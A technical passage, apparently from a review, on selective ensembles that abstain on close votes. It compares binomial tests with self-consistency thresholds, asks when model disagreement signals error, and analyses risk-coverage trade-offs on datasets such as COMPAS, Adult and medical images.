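| Seizure | 6.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 57% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 52% |
| Warfarin | 9.8% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 58% |

Voting alone removes most of the conflicts, and selective ensembles remove the rest by abstaining on about as many cases as ordinary ensembles still contradict each other on. German Credit stands out because it is small, with 700 training examples and 200 test cases. Leaving out one example led to less abstention than changing the seed, with rates of 7.9% on German Credit and 1.8% on Adult.

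The last column follows from the accuracies Black and colleagues report, which count every abstention as an error. On Adult, accuracy is 83.0% for selective ensembles and 84.2% for ordinary ensembles. Both return the same label whenever the selective ensemble predicts, so the 1.2-point difference must come from cases where the selective ensemble abstained although its leading label was right. It abstained on 2.4% of all cases, so the leading label was right in half of the abstentions. On German Credit, the difference is 74.7 − 66.4 = 8.3 points and the abstention rate is 16.5%, so the leading label was again right in about half.

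Rounding makes these shares imprecise when few cases are involved, but all five are close to one half. All the tasks have two labels except warfarin, which has three possible doses. On the two-label tasks, the leading label was therefore barely more accurate than a coin toss for the abstained cases.

### A large majority and a repeatable one

With ten members, the binomial test at α = 0.05 and a fixed threshold of κ = 0.75 both require nine votes. Their requirements diverge as the ensemble grows.

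| Members | Votes required by the test (α = 0.05) | As a share | Votes required by κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always abstains | – | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 13 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 60% | 87 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 53% | 854 |

The fixed threshold requires about 85% of the votes however many members the ensemble has, and extra members only make the estimate of that share more precise. The test requires a majority that another ensemble would be likely to repeat, so even a small lead is sufficient when the ensemble is large enough. If 60% of all possible models would vote 1, an ensemble of 20 using the test predicts about 13% of the time, one of 101 about half the time and one of 1,000 almost always. A system with κ = 0.75 continues to abstain on this 60 to 40 split. With enough members, the test allows a prediction in every case except an exact tie.

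The abstention rate of a selective ensemble therefore depends on how much computation the operator has available. On Adult, the rate fell from 4.3% with ten members to 2.4% with twenty, and on German Credit it fell from 29.1% to 16.5%. Under the unanimity rule for medical images, the rate tends to rise as members are added.

A stricter α raises the number of votes required. At α = 0.01, an ensemble of twenty needs 17 votes, and its abstention rate rises to 4.0% on Adult and 27.0% on German Credit. Going from 15 to 20 members at this level lowered the abstention rate on German Credit only from 27.8% to 27.0%, probably because the required share of votes hardly changed, from 87% (13 of 15) to 85% (17 of 20).

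Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, use a related method to save computation. They run the members of an ensemble one at a time, in random order, and stop once the remaining votes are unlikely to reverse the current majority. Suppose that 19 of the first 20 trees in a forest of 101 vote 1. The full forest can choose 0 only if at most 50 of its trees vote 1. Even if exactly 50 do, the chance that 19 or more of them are among the first 20 is about 1 in 400,000.

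Kalman and Moscovich calculate the stopping rule that runs the fewest members on average while keeping disagreement with the full vote below a chosen limit. One version meets this limit for every possible vote split, and another meets it on average over an assumed distribution of splits. They don't need to assume the members are independent, because the random order alone determines how informative the first votes are about the rest. On most of their data sets, the method ran a quarter of the members or fewer while disagreeing with the full ensemble on 0.1% of cases.

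This method never abstains, and it defines the correct answer as the vote of one particular ensemble. If the forest votes 51 to 50 for label 1, then 1 counts as correct, even though another forest might well choose 0. Black and colleagues' test would abstain on such a vote because it concerns all the models that the procedure could have produced.

### Whether a repeatable majority can be arbitrary

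Cooper and colleagues object that selective ensembles do not deal with arbitrariness in general. When the vote is close, they argue, the majority label is not very meaningful, even if the ensemble is large enough to identify it reliably. If 60% of all possible models would label a defendant high-risk, training a thousand of them establishes beyond reasonable doubt that this is the majority label, but 40% of possible models would still disagree. In their view, selective ensembles move the arbitrariness into how votes are combined instead of removing it. They prefer to let the operator decide how much agreement a prediction needs.

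The accuracy figures partly support them. As ensembles grew from ten to twenty members, the abstention rate on Adult fell by 1.9 percentage points and correct predictions rose by 1.0 point, so only about 53% of the newly released predictions were right, compared with 84% of all the ordinary ensemble's predictions. On German Credit, however, about 70% of the newly released predictions were right, not far below the overall 75%. Ensembles of twenty still abstained on closer cases, where the leading label was right only about half the time. A much larger ensemble would release most of those predictions too, but it probably wouldn't make them more accurate, since ordinary ensembles were practically as accurate with 5 members as with 20.

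Even when a label is repeatable, the reasons for it can be unstable. Black and colleagues prove that two networks can give every case the same label yet respond entirely differently to small changes in the input, except very close to the decision boundary. On German Credit, two networks with different seeds shared, on average, just over one of the five features that most influenced a prediction. Averaging over an ensemble made the feature rankings more similar, but the binomial test uses only the labels.

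The best defense of the rule is that Black and colleagues designed it to keep predictions consistent. They treat preventing inconsistent predictions and abstaining from uncertain ones as separate goals, and they write that "the purpose of abstention is to guarantee consistency". They did not expect it to have much effect on accuracy. The rule achieves its purpose. A bank that retrains its system with new seeds will very rarely reverse a selective ensemble's decision about an unchanged application, though it may switch between deciding and abstaining. Cooper and colleagues also rely on repeatable majorities in super ensembling, where a bag reports even a narrow majority.

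The two papers differ mainly on what makes a decision arbitrary. One standard is whether a rerun of the whole system could have produced the opposite label. A large enough ensemble solves that problem, at least for the kind of randomness that its members vary. The 40% of models that disagree about the defendant then matter little, because no single model makes the decision. Under the other standard, a decision is arbitrary when equally defensible models are seriously divided over it, and adding members only measures the division more precisely. This second standard seems more relevant to a defendant or a loan applicant when the result is close, because the label may be stable and still be little better than a guess.

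An operator can also require a vote to pass both the self-consistency threshold and the binomial test. With 101 members, κ = 0.75 requires a vote of at least 87 to 14, which easily passes the binomial test. With five members, a unanimous vote meets the threshold but fails the test, because a case that evenly divides all possible models would produce a unanimous vote about 6% of the time. The operator could also change the test to check whether significantly more than 85.4% of all possible models agree, the share at which self-consistency reaches 0.75. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, this would take 93 of 101 votes.

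## When disagreement signals error and when it does not

On the cases where Black and colleagues' selective ensembles abstained, the leading label was right only about half the time. This fits the usual argument for abstaining on close votes:

1. The members differ only in the sample they trained on, so their disagreement about a case measures variance.
2. Variance causes error. If there are two labels and two members disagree, one of them is wrong.
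3. Majority votes should therefore be wrong more often when they are close.

A short calculation shows how much the second premise establishes. Suppose that a share p of the members vote 1 on some case, and that cases with the same description have label 1 with probability q. A randomly chosen member is wrong with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it always lies between the minority's share of the vote and the majority's. Any disagreement therefore guarantees some error among the members. After a vote of 51 to 50, a random member is wrong about half the time, whatever the label is. After a vote of 87 to 14, it is wrong between 14% and 86% of the time. After a unanimous vote, the range is 0% to 100%, so agreement doesn't rule out error.

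The conclusion is about majority votes, though, and the vote alone does not limit how often the majority is wrong. In Breiman's example, only 60% of the models vote for a label that is right 90% of the time, so abstaining would discard a good prediction. Whether close majorities are wrong more often than clear ones depends on how noise and bias vary across cases.

### Three invented cases

A bank wants to predict whether a self-employed diver will repay a loan. About 90% of such people would, but only a handful of past borrowers in the data resemble this one. The members' estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off, depending on which of those borrowers each member trained on, and the vote splits evenly. A member picked at random is wrong half the time, while the best possible classifier would be wrong only 10% of the time. Disagreement signals error here because the members disagree for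 lack of data, which also causes most of their errors.

The same bank has lent to thousands of salaried tenants with one missed payment, and 60% of them repaid. Every member estimates a repayment probability close to 0.6, so it predicts repayment. The vote is unanimous, but 40% of these predictions are wrong. No classifier could do better with the available features, so all of this error is noise.

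In the third case, a clinic uses bagged logistic regression to predict whether a drug will help a patient. The drug helps people who have only one of two mutations but harms those who have both. Both mutations have positive weights in every bootstrap sample, so every member wrongly predicts that a patient with both will benefit. This error comes from bias, since a model that included the interaction between the mutations could be right every time.

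| Case | Vote | Self-consistency | Error rate of a random member | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diver, few similar borrowers | evenly split | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| Tenant, thousands of similar borrowers | unanimous | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Patient with both mutations | unanimous | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The prediction for the tenant would look less certain if the bank had less data. Suppose it had lent to only 25 such tenants, of whom 15 repaid, and each member predicts the more common outcome among the tenants in its bootstrap sample. About 15% of the members would predict default, so the self-consistency would be roughly 0.74, and a system with κ = 0.75 would usually abstain. With 1,000 tenants, of whom 600 repaid, almost no member would predict default. The predictions are wrong 40% of the time in both cases, but the system abstains only in the case with 25 tenants.

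### If noise and bias are unevenly spread

Cooper and colleagues argue that the error rate must be higher on the abstained cases than on the predicted ones. They start from an identity. If the system abstains on U cases with error rate u and predicts V cases with error rate v, then the error rate t on all T = U + V cases satisfies

T·t = U·u + V·v.

This means only that t is an average of u and v, and it would also hold if u were smaller than v. The argument also assumes that noise and bias are equally distributed over both sets. The abstained cases then have the same noise and bias as the others but more variance, so their error rate is higher. Cooper and colleagues call the assumption reasonable on average in their setup.

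If disagreement is a poor enough guide to error, abstaining raises the error rate on the cases the system still answers. Suppose an ensemble classifies 1,000 cases. Its members disagree on 200 that are unusual but not very noisy, and the majority vote is right on about 90% of these. The members agree on the other 800, which are common and noisy, but are wrong on 20% of them. Without abstaining, the ensemble makes about 20 + 160 = 180 mistakes, an error rate of 18%. If it abstains on the 200 disputed cases, it makes 160 mistakes on the remaining 800, a selective error of 20%.

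Real data sets do not seem to behave like this very often. On the Old Adult census data, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate of nearly 40% on the cases where simple ensembling abstained, compared with 8% on the cases it predicted.

Noise is probably not spread evenly in practice, but its distribution often helps abstention. With a cut-off of 0.5, members disagree most easily about cases whose probability of label 1 is near 0.5, and these are also the noisiest cases, so close votes tend to combine high variance with high noise. The tenants are an exception because the bank has enough data for members to agree that even a probability of 0.6 is above the cut-off.

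When one kind of error is worse than the other, the closest votes and the noisiest outcomes tend to belong to different defendants. If missing a reoffender has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the cut-off is 0.25. Members will tend to agree on label 1 for a defendant whose probability of reoffending is 0.5 and to disagree about one whose probability is 0.25. The prediction for the first defendant is wrong half the time, while predicting 0 for the second would be wrong only a quarter of the time. But the expected loss is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second, whichever label the second gets. Disagreement around the cut-off therefore still marks the decisions with the highest expected loss, even if they don't have the highest error rate.

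Bias is harder to deal with. More training data of the same kind would not help the patient with both mutations, and neither would more members or a stricter threshold.

### Why deep trees also reveal label noise

The tenants' vote was unanimous because each member estimated a rate from many borrowers and then applied a cut-off. A fully grown decision tree instead bases each prediction on only the few training examples at the end of a branch, and different bootstrap samples put different tenants there. If 60% of tenants repaid, about 60% of the trees will predict repayment and 40% default. The self-consistency is then about 0.52, so the system abstains.

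The votes of such trees are similar to a sample of the labels of nearby training examples. They split when those labels are mixed, so they reflect label noise as well as variance. Logistic regression mostly averages the noise away before it votes. The accuracy figures on COMPAS fit this explanation. Cooper and colleagues' random forests reproduced far more of their training labels than their logistic regressions did, although the two methods are usually about equally accurate on new cases. Many of the labels the forests reproduced must therefore have been ones that no general pattern could predict.

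The votes are an imperfect sample of nearby labels, however, because all members draw on the same training set. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each member copies the label of the closest training example in its bootstrap sample. The closest example in the full training set is in 63% of the samples, and either it or the second closest is in about 86% of them. If these two have the same label, that label gets at least 86% of the votes on average, which is enough for κ = 0.75. Among the tenants this happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Such an ensemble would make a prediction for about half of the tenants, and which half would depend on the labels of the two borrowers who happened to be most similar to each tenant. Trees probably do better, since their splits also change from sample to sample and use a wider range of neighbours.

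How well disagreement indicates noise also depends on settings that seem unrelated to abstention. If every branch must end with at least 100 examples, about 97% of the trees will predict repayment for a tenant and self-consistency rises to 0.95, but the prediction is still wrong 40% of the time. Super ensembling has a similar effect, because it can turn a 60 to 40 split among trees into near-unanimity among bags. This may be one reason it makes more mistakes on the cases it predicts.

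### When disagreement equals error

In the example of the fully grown trees, two trees disagree about a tenant with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A single tree is wrong with the same probability, since the tenant's actual label is also 1 with probability 0.6. The second tree's vote can therefore be used in place of the true label to estimate the first tree's error rate.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. If an ensemble is calibrated, the expected rate at which two of its models disagree equals the expected error rate of one model. Calibrated here means that the share of models voting for a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, of the cases on which 80% of the models vote 1, 80% have label 1.

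With two labels, the proof takes a few lines. Collect all cases on which a share p of the models vote 1.

- Two models disagree on such a case if one votes 1 and the other 0, which has probability 2p(1 − p).
- By calibration, a share p of these cases have label 1. A random model is wrong on them with probability 1 − p.
- The remaining share, 1 − p, have label 0, and a random model is wrong on them with probability p.
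- The error rate is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), the same as the disagreement rate.

The equality holds for every value of p, so it also holds for the whole data set. The average error rate of a member is one minus the average self-consistency.

For a calibrated ensemble, the threshold would therefore limit the error rate among accepted cases. A case with a self-consistency of exactly 0.75 has 85.4% of the votes on one side. Among such cases, a random member would be wrong 25% of the time and the majority vote 14.6% of the time. Both error rates would be lower among cases with higher self-consistency.

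The result holds for groups of cases but not for each case. Suppose 80% of the models vote 1 on each of 100 cases, and 80 of those cases have label 1. The disagreement rate is 32% on every case. The error rate is 20% on the cases with label 1 and 80% on the other 20, so it matches the disagreement rate only when averaged over all 100 cases.

Calibration can fail even when the ensemble is unanimous. In the tenant example, every member predicts repayment, but only 60% of the tenants repay. The patient with both mutations is a more extreme example. The theorem applies to any kind of model, but its condition excludes exactly the cases in which agreement is misleading.

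Jiang and colleagues wanted to explain why pairs of models trained on separate data sets disagreed about as often as each model was wrong. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported this in 2020 for neural networks, decision trees and other kinds of models. There is no obvious reason for the two rates to match. If two models each have an error rate of 10%, their disagreement rate could be anything from 0%, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same case.

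Jiang and colleagues found that the disagreement rate nearly equals the error rate even for networks trained on the same data. They trained 100 networks per condition on 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. Networks that differed in both their training images and their starting weights disagreed on 34.8% of the test images and were wrong on 33.6%. Networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% and were wrong on 33.7%. All of these networks fitted their training labels almost perfectly, much like deep trees. Members of a bagged ensemble share some but not all of their training examples, so their results may fall between those of the two conditions.

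Even when the average error rate equals the average disagreement rate, disagreement is still a weak basis for abstaining. With two labels, a member's error rate on a case is at least half the disagreement rate on it. If the averages are equal, at least half of all errors must therefore fall on cases with some disagreement, but nearly half could fall on unanimous cases.

### The objection that the result is circular

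Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, simplify the proof and argue that the theorem is less useful than it seems. Disagreement is appealing because measuring it requires no labels, but confirming that it equals error means checking that the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, which does require labels. Anyone who has labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the critique.

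The theorem assumes calibration, but Kirsch and Gal found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased. They trained an ensemble of 25 networks on the same kind of small photographs and gradually admitted test images with more disagreement. Calibration declined by every measure they used, even though the test images came from the same source as the training images. The theorem therefore gives the weakest assurance about high-disagreement inputs, which matter most when deciding whether to abstain.

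Yet in the same experiment, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal regard this as an intriguing property of such ensembles that the calibration measures do not explain. Abstention needs only a ranking, so if cases with more disagreement are wrong more often, leaving them out lowers the selective error, even when the disagreement rate does not equal the error rate. The circularity is also less of a problem here, because an operator who has labels for a few hundred past cases can check whether errors are concentrated among the close votes, and then use the votes on new, unlabeled cases.

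### Medical images and shared mistakes

Lockfisch and colleagues ran a broad test with 1,500 networks. For their main experiments, they trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical image sets and four network types. Citing the result about disagreement and error, they expected more accurate networks to agree more often. To check this, they replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million from the same family. On retinal scans and on breast ultrasound, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three image sets, both accuracy and agreement changed by less than one point.

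The two rates moved together but were not equal. The following figures are for ResNet50, one of the four network types. For chest X-rays, the error rate is that of the most accurate of the 50 networks, so the average error rate across the 50 must be at least as high.

| Images | Error rate of a network | Rate at which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 5.6% | 4.1% |
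| Retinal scans | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 16.8% or more | 3.3% |

On every image set, the networks disagreed less often than they were wrong, and on chest X-rays they disagreed about one-fifth as often. For each X-ray, the networks decided whether each of five conditions was present. With only two possible answers, two networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. They disagreed on 3.3% of the decisions, so each network was wrong alone on about 1.6%. Each was wrong on at least 16.8% overall, so the other network shared roughly nine out of ten of its mistakes.

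When Lockfisch and colleagues required two, five or ten networks to agree before making a prediction, accuracy on the predicted images generally improved across their data sets. On chest X-rays, though, the networks consistently agreed on a group of errors, so the unanimity rule could do little about them. Adding more networks of the same kind would not expose these errors, because the new networks would probably make them too.

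Several features of the training may have contributed. The networks of each type started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the last layer, so they were less likely to diverge. They went through the X-ray training set only once, compared with 5 to 15 times for the other image sets. A single pass leaves little opportunity to memorise individual labels, so these networks may have behaved more like logistic regressions than like deep trees. Some training labels were also marked as uncertain, and the researchers counted these as "present" for three of the five conditions and "absent" for the other two. If that convention was often wrong, every network learned the same mistake. Bootstrap sampling would have made the networks more diverse without correcting the labels.

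Switching to the larger network reduced the number of abdominal CT and retinal scans that all 50 models gave the same wrong label. Some of these errors disappeared, and others became disagreements, which an abstention rule can catch. On the X-rays, the switch hardly changed overall accuracy or agreement, but about 5% of cases went from unanimous to divided or the other way round. A unanimous vote from one type of network may therefore not carry over to another.

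### Agreement compared with a model's own confidence

An ensemble of 101 members takes far more computation to train and run than a single model. A single model also provides a measure of uncertainty, called its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. Is agreement among the members any better than confidence at identifying likely errors?

The invented cases suggest that confidence and disagreement can each reveal uncertainty that the other misses. A well-calibrated logistic regression gives the tenant a probability of 0.6, which indicates uncertainty even though the vote is unanimous. For the diver, a single deep tree may report a probability of 1 because the only similar borrower in its sample repaid, and only a comparison with other trees shows that this probability is unreliable. Averaging the members' probabilities combines the two signals and gives about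 0.6 for the tenant and about 0.5 for the diver. Neither signal warns the clinic about the patient with both mutations, because all the models are confident and agree.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 data sets, of which 20 contained images and 24 contained tables. They set each method a target coverage between 70% and 99% and measured its selective error, divided by the error rate of always predicting the most common label. Three of the methods matter here:

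- A single network abstains when its confidence is low.
- An ensemble of networks with different starting weights abstains when its average confidence is low.
- An ensemble of the same kind abstains when the entropy of its outputs is high, which its inventors intended as a measure of disagreement.

The ensemble with averaged confidence had the best average rank at every coverage level that Pugnana and colleagues tested for significance, but its advantage over the single network was small. On data sets with more than two labels, its relative error at 70% coverage was 0.117, compared with 0.127 for the single network. On two-label data sets the figures were 0.365 and 0.363, so the single network was marginally ahead. At each level tested for significance, at least nine methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The entropy-based ensemble did significantly worse than the leading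 methods at one or more of these levels. Pugnana and colleagues remark that the spread of an ensemble's outputs is not straightforwardly related to whether its prediction is correct.

These results may not hold for bagged trees, since all the methods used neural networks and none used bootstrap samples. A deep tree's confidence is nearly useless because it is close to 1 almost everywhere, so voting adds more for trees than for a network that already gives sensible probabilities. Still, the benchmark is evidence against the idea that disagreement is generally the better signal. An operator who has already trained an ensemble can average its probabilities without further training, and should at least compare the two rankings on labelled cases.

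Another weakness of using a single network's confidence to abstain is that the abstention rate can depend on the network's random starting point, which average error rates don't show. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) trained 50 networks on the same medical data from different random starting points. They ranked each network's predictions by an uncertainty score computed from its own probabilities. At a 10% error rate, the share of cases a network could predict ranged from 56% to 69%. An operator who trains one network and uses its probabilities to abstain might therefore have to send between 31% and 44% of cases to human reviewers.

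Their remedy is to combine the probabilities of all 50 networks in a way that keeps track of how much they vary. For each case, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Let μ be the networks' average probability for one label and σ² the variance of their probabilities for it. The fit requires a concentration parameter, which they estimate for each label as

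μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

and then average over the labels. It is large when the networks give nearly the same probabilities and small when they differ widely. The system abstains when the total variance of the fitted distribution is too high. This total is close to the sum of the σ² over all labels, so the score essentially measures disagreement, though in probabilities instead of votes. It has the same blind spot for the tenant, because the variance is almost zero when every network says 0.6.

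On 1,002 test images of skin conditions, the method made predictions for 70% of cases, with 89.9% accuracy. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki compare it with two evidential networks, which are single networks trained to output a Dirichlet distribution directly. These made predictions for 56% and 63% of cases, with accuracies of 91.4% and 91.3%.

Without abstaining, the ensemble was wrong on 203 images, compared with 249 and 240 for the evidential networks. Because it made fewer errors at the start, its higher coverage does not show that its disagreement was better at finding errors. It abstained on 301 images and would have been wrong on 132 of them, or 44%. For the evidential networks, that share was 45% and 50%. Comparing the disagreement score with the average confidence of the same 50 networks would be a fairer test.

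### Disagreement between models trained on corrected labels

In one experiment, disagreement clearly did better than a model's own confidence, but the models were not produced by bagging. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, study training data in which some recorded labels are wrong. They assume a probability that each label is wrong, randomly flip labels according to these probabilities and train a new model on the altered data rather than on a bootstrap sample. By default, they discard any set of flips whose overall rate is more than 10% above or below the expected rate. Repeating this many times gives a collection of models, each trained on one possible version of the correct labels. The disagreement score for a case is the share of these models that contradict the model trained on the recorded labels.

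They applied this to 992 laboratory experiments that looked for enhancers, stretches of DNA that regulate genes. The task was to predict which experiments would succeed, so that researchers could skip the others. When the system abstained on 20% of cases, using disagreement instead of the logistic regression's own confidence raised the hit rate (the share of selected experiments that succeeded) by 10.7%. This is one small data set. If the test set was a fifth of the data, as in the paper's clinical experiments, it contained only about 200 experiments, and a few more or fewer successes would noticeably change the result.

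Bootstrapped logistic regressions mostly average label noise away, but disagreement between the logistic regressions here is informative, probably because the label flips all go in one direction. A recorded success in these data may have been a false positive, so the method changes some successes to failures, but it treats every recorded failure as correct. The new models are therefore trained on fewer doubtful successes and differ systematically from the original model. They can reveal a mistake that every bootstrapped model would share because all of them were trained on the same false positives.

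This advantage depends on the assumed error probabilities. Nagaraj and colleagues name this dependence as the main limitation of their approach. For the enhancer data, they used each experiment's p-value as the probability that a true failure had been recorded as a success. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect, so this use of it is debatable. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the models will disagree about the wrong cases. A bagged ensemble doesn't need these probabilities, but it treats its labels as correct.

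### Repeated answers from language models

People also use voting with language models, asking a model the same question many times and treating agreement among the answers as a sign that the answer is right. The answers vary because the model samples each word from probabilities it learned in training. Unlike the votes of 101 ensemble members, 101 such answers all come from one trained model, so they can't show whether a model trained on other data would have answered differently.

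A vote among repeated samples from one model is closer to a measurement of that model's confidence. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, repeated samples will split about 60 to 40. Jiang and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers this situation. If a single probabilistic model is calibrated and two answers are drawn from it independently, the rate at which they disagree equals the error rate of a single answer. Repeated answers can therefore reveal uncertainty already present in the model's probabilities. But if the model learned a false claim and assigns it a probability of 0.99, it will repeat the claim nearly every time.

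Asking several different models does vary the training, but how much this helps depends on how many errors they share. Suppose that three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of the questions, and only 1.5% of these unanimous answers are wrong. Now suppose that each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but on 10% of the questions all three make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from the same websites, and their other errors are independent. All three now agree on 73% of the questions, but almost 14% of the unanimous answers are wrong. Someone who sees only the answers would probably trust the second group more because its members agree more often, and would need questions with known answers to discover that its unanimous answers are less reliable.

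## How error falls as the abstention rate rises

When an operator raises the threshold, the ensemble abstains more often and its selective error changes. The trade-off curve plots selective error against abstention rate, and one identity governs its shape. Let t be the ensemble's error rate on all cases, a its abstention rate, u its abstained-set error and v its selective error. Divided by the number of cases, the identity that Cooper and colleagues use for the number of mistakes becomes

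t = a·u + (1 − a)·v.

Moving the threshold only shifts mistakes from the predicted cases to the abstained ones. The majority votes stay the same, so t does not change.

Suppose the operator raises the threshold slightly, so that the ensemble abstains on a further small share da of all cases, and that the majority vote is wrong on a fraction e of them. The mistakes on predicted cases make up a share (1 − a)·v of all cases, and this share falls by e·da. The product rule gives (1 − a)·dv − v·da = −e·da, and therefore

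dv/da = (v − e)/(1 − a).

Abstaining on more cases lowers the selective error (the error rate on the cases the ensemble still answers) only if the newly withheld cases have a higher error rate than the current selective error. The ensemble needn't be guessing on those cases, or even doing worse than its overall average. If the selective error is 5%, abstaining on cases with a 10% error rate lowers it, though the ensemble then withholds nine correct predictions for every mistake it avoids. If the selective error is 30%, abstaining on cases with a 20% error rate raises it.

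Because of the divisor 1 − a, a given difference between e and v changes the selective error faster as the abstention rate rises. At an abstention rate of 90%, the selective error changes ten times as fast as at zero.

### Random abstention and perfect ranking

Two reference curves help in judging a real one. An ensemble that abstained at random would reject cases with an average error rate of t at every step, so v would stay at t and the curve would be flat. An ensemble with a perfect ranking would abstain on all its mistakes before giving up any correct prediction. Its selective error would be

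v = (t − a)/(1 − a)

until a reaches t, and zero from there on. With t = 30%, that is 22% at an abstention rate of 10%, 12.5% at 20% and zero at 30%.

The following example has ten cases, numbered from the closest vote (1) to the clearest (10). Ensemble A is wrong on cases 1, 3 and 10, and its vote on case 10 is unanimous. Ensemble B is wrong on cases 4, 5 and 6. Both have an error rate of 30% without abstention.

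| Cases abstained on | Selective error of A | Selective error of B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 25% | 38% | 13% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 0% |
| 4 | 17% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second abstention raises A's selective error because it removes a correct prediction. After three abstentions, A's only remaining mistake is the unanimous one, and every further abstention raises the selective error. B's selective error rises for three abstentions and then falls to zero.

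### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the selective error averaged over all abstention rates. Over the ten rows here, this average is 0.34 for A and 0.20 for B, compared with 0.30 for random abstention and 0.06 for a perfect ranking. Subtracting the area for a perfect ranking gives the excess area, which is 0.27 for A and 0.13 for B.

By this measure, A is worse than abstaining at random. But if the reviewer has time for three of the ten cases, the operator should choose A, which would be wrong on 14% of the remaining seven, compared with 43% for B. If the reviewer has time for six, B is the better choice. The area averages over abstention rates the operator would never use, and it heavily weights mistakes on the clearest votes. A's mistake on a unanimous vote accounts for 0.29 of its area of 0.34, and its other two mistakes together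 account for only 0.04.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, review several alternatives. Models that are already accurate without abstaining do better on the plain area, however well or badly they rank their predictions. Some researchers therefore prefer AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one. AUROC is 0.62 for A and 0.57 for B, but a model with a worse trade-off curve can have a higher AUROC.

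A measure from 2024 multiplies the error rate on answered cases by coverage before averaging, so that results from the few cases left at high abstention rates count for less. The product is the number of mistakes on answered cases as a share of all cases. Its average is 0.14 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.165 for random abstention, which reverses the order of the two ensembles. An operator who knows roughly how many cases the downstream process can take will learn more from the part of the curve that matches that number than from any of these averages.

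### Results at a threshold of 0.75

Cooper and colleagues measured one point on the curve for each ensemble, using κ = 0.75 and 101 members, and averaged the results over ten train/test splits. They report results separately for two demographic groups in each data set. The COMPAS ranges below span the two racial groups. The Old Adult figures are averages across men and women, with women weighted at one third, roughly the share implied by the reported error rates.

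| Data and type of model | Error of a single model | Simple ensembling: abstention rate | Simple ensembling: selective error | Super ensembling: abstention rate | Super ensembling: selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 33% | 22–23% | 28–29% | 4% | 31–32% |
| COMPAS, decision trees | 38–39% | 62–64% | 22–24% | 12–15% | 32–33% |
| COMPAS, random forests | 36–37% | 54% | 23–24% | 11% | 30–32% |
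| Old Adult, logistic regression | 15% | 4% | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| Old Adult, decision trees | 19% | 31% | 7% | 6% | 14% |
| Old Adult, random forests | 17% | 23% | 8% | 4% | 14% |

In every row, simple ensembling abstains more often and makes fewer mistakes than super ensembling. For every 1,000 people in the COMPAS data, super ensembling with random forests makes about 280 mistakes and abstains on 107 people. Simple ensembling makes about 110 mistakes and abstains on 540. The additional abstentions, about 430, avoid about 170 mistakes, or about two for every five abstentions.

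At the same threshold, different types of model abstain at very different rates. A single logistic regression is more accurate on COMPAS than a single random forest, but the logistic regression ensemble has a higher selective error than the random forest ensemble because it abstains less than half as often. These figures don't show which type of model has the better trade-off between error and abstention, because they don't compare errors at the same abstention rate.

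Cooper and colleagues found an even larger contrast when they predicted income from a newer and much larger set of Californian census records. Decision trees abstained on about half of the cases, and their error rate fell from 24–26% to 7–8%. Logistic regressions abstained on only 1%, and their error rate stayed between 21% and 22%. With so much data, the logistic regressions hardly differed from one another, so abstaining at a threshold of 0.75 removed almost none of their errors.

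### Checking the results against the identity

For random forests on Old Adult, simple ensembling had an abstention rate of 23%, a selective error of 8% and, as already mentioned, an abstained-set error of nearly 40%. The identity then gives

t ≈ 0.23 × 0.40 + 0.77 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15.

t is the error rate of the ensemble's majority vote, which is usually lower than the 17% the table lists for a single model. Using 17% for t would imply an error rate of about 47% on the abstained set. Voting accounts for roughly two points of the fall from 17% to 8%, and abstention for the other seven.

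The super ensembling results give about the same t. The super ensembling system abstained on 4% of cases and was wrong on 14% of the rest. Even if its majority vote had been wrong on half of the abstained cases, its error rate on all cases would have been about 15%.

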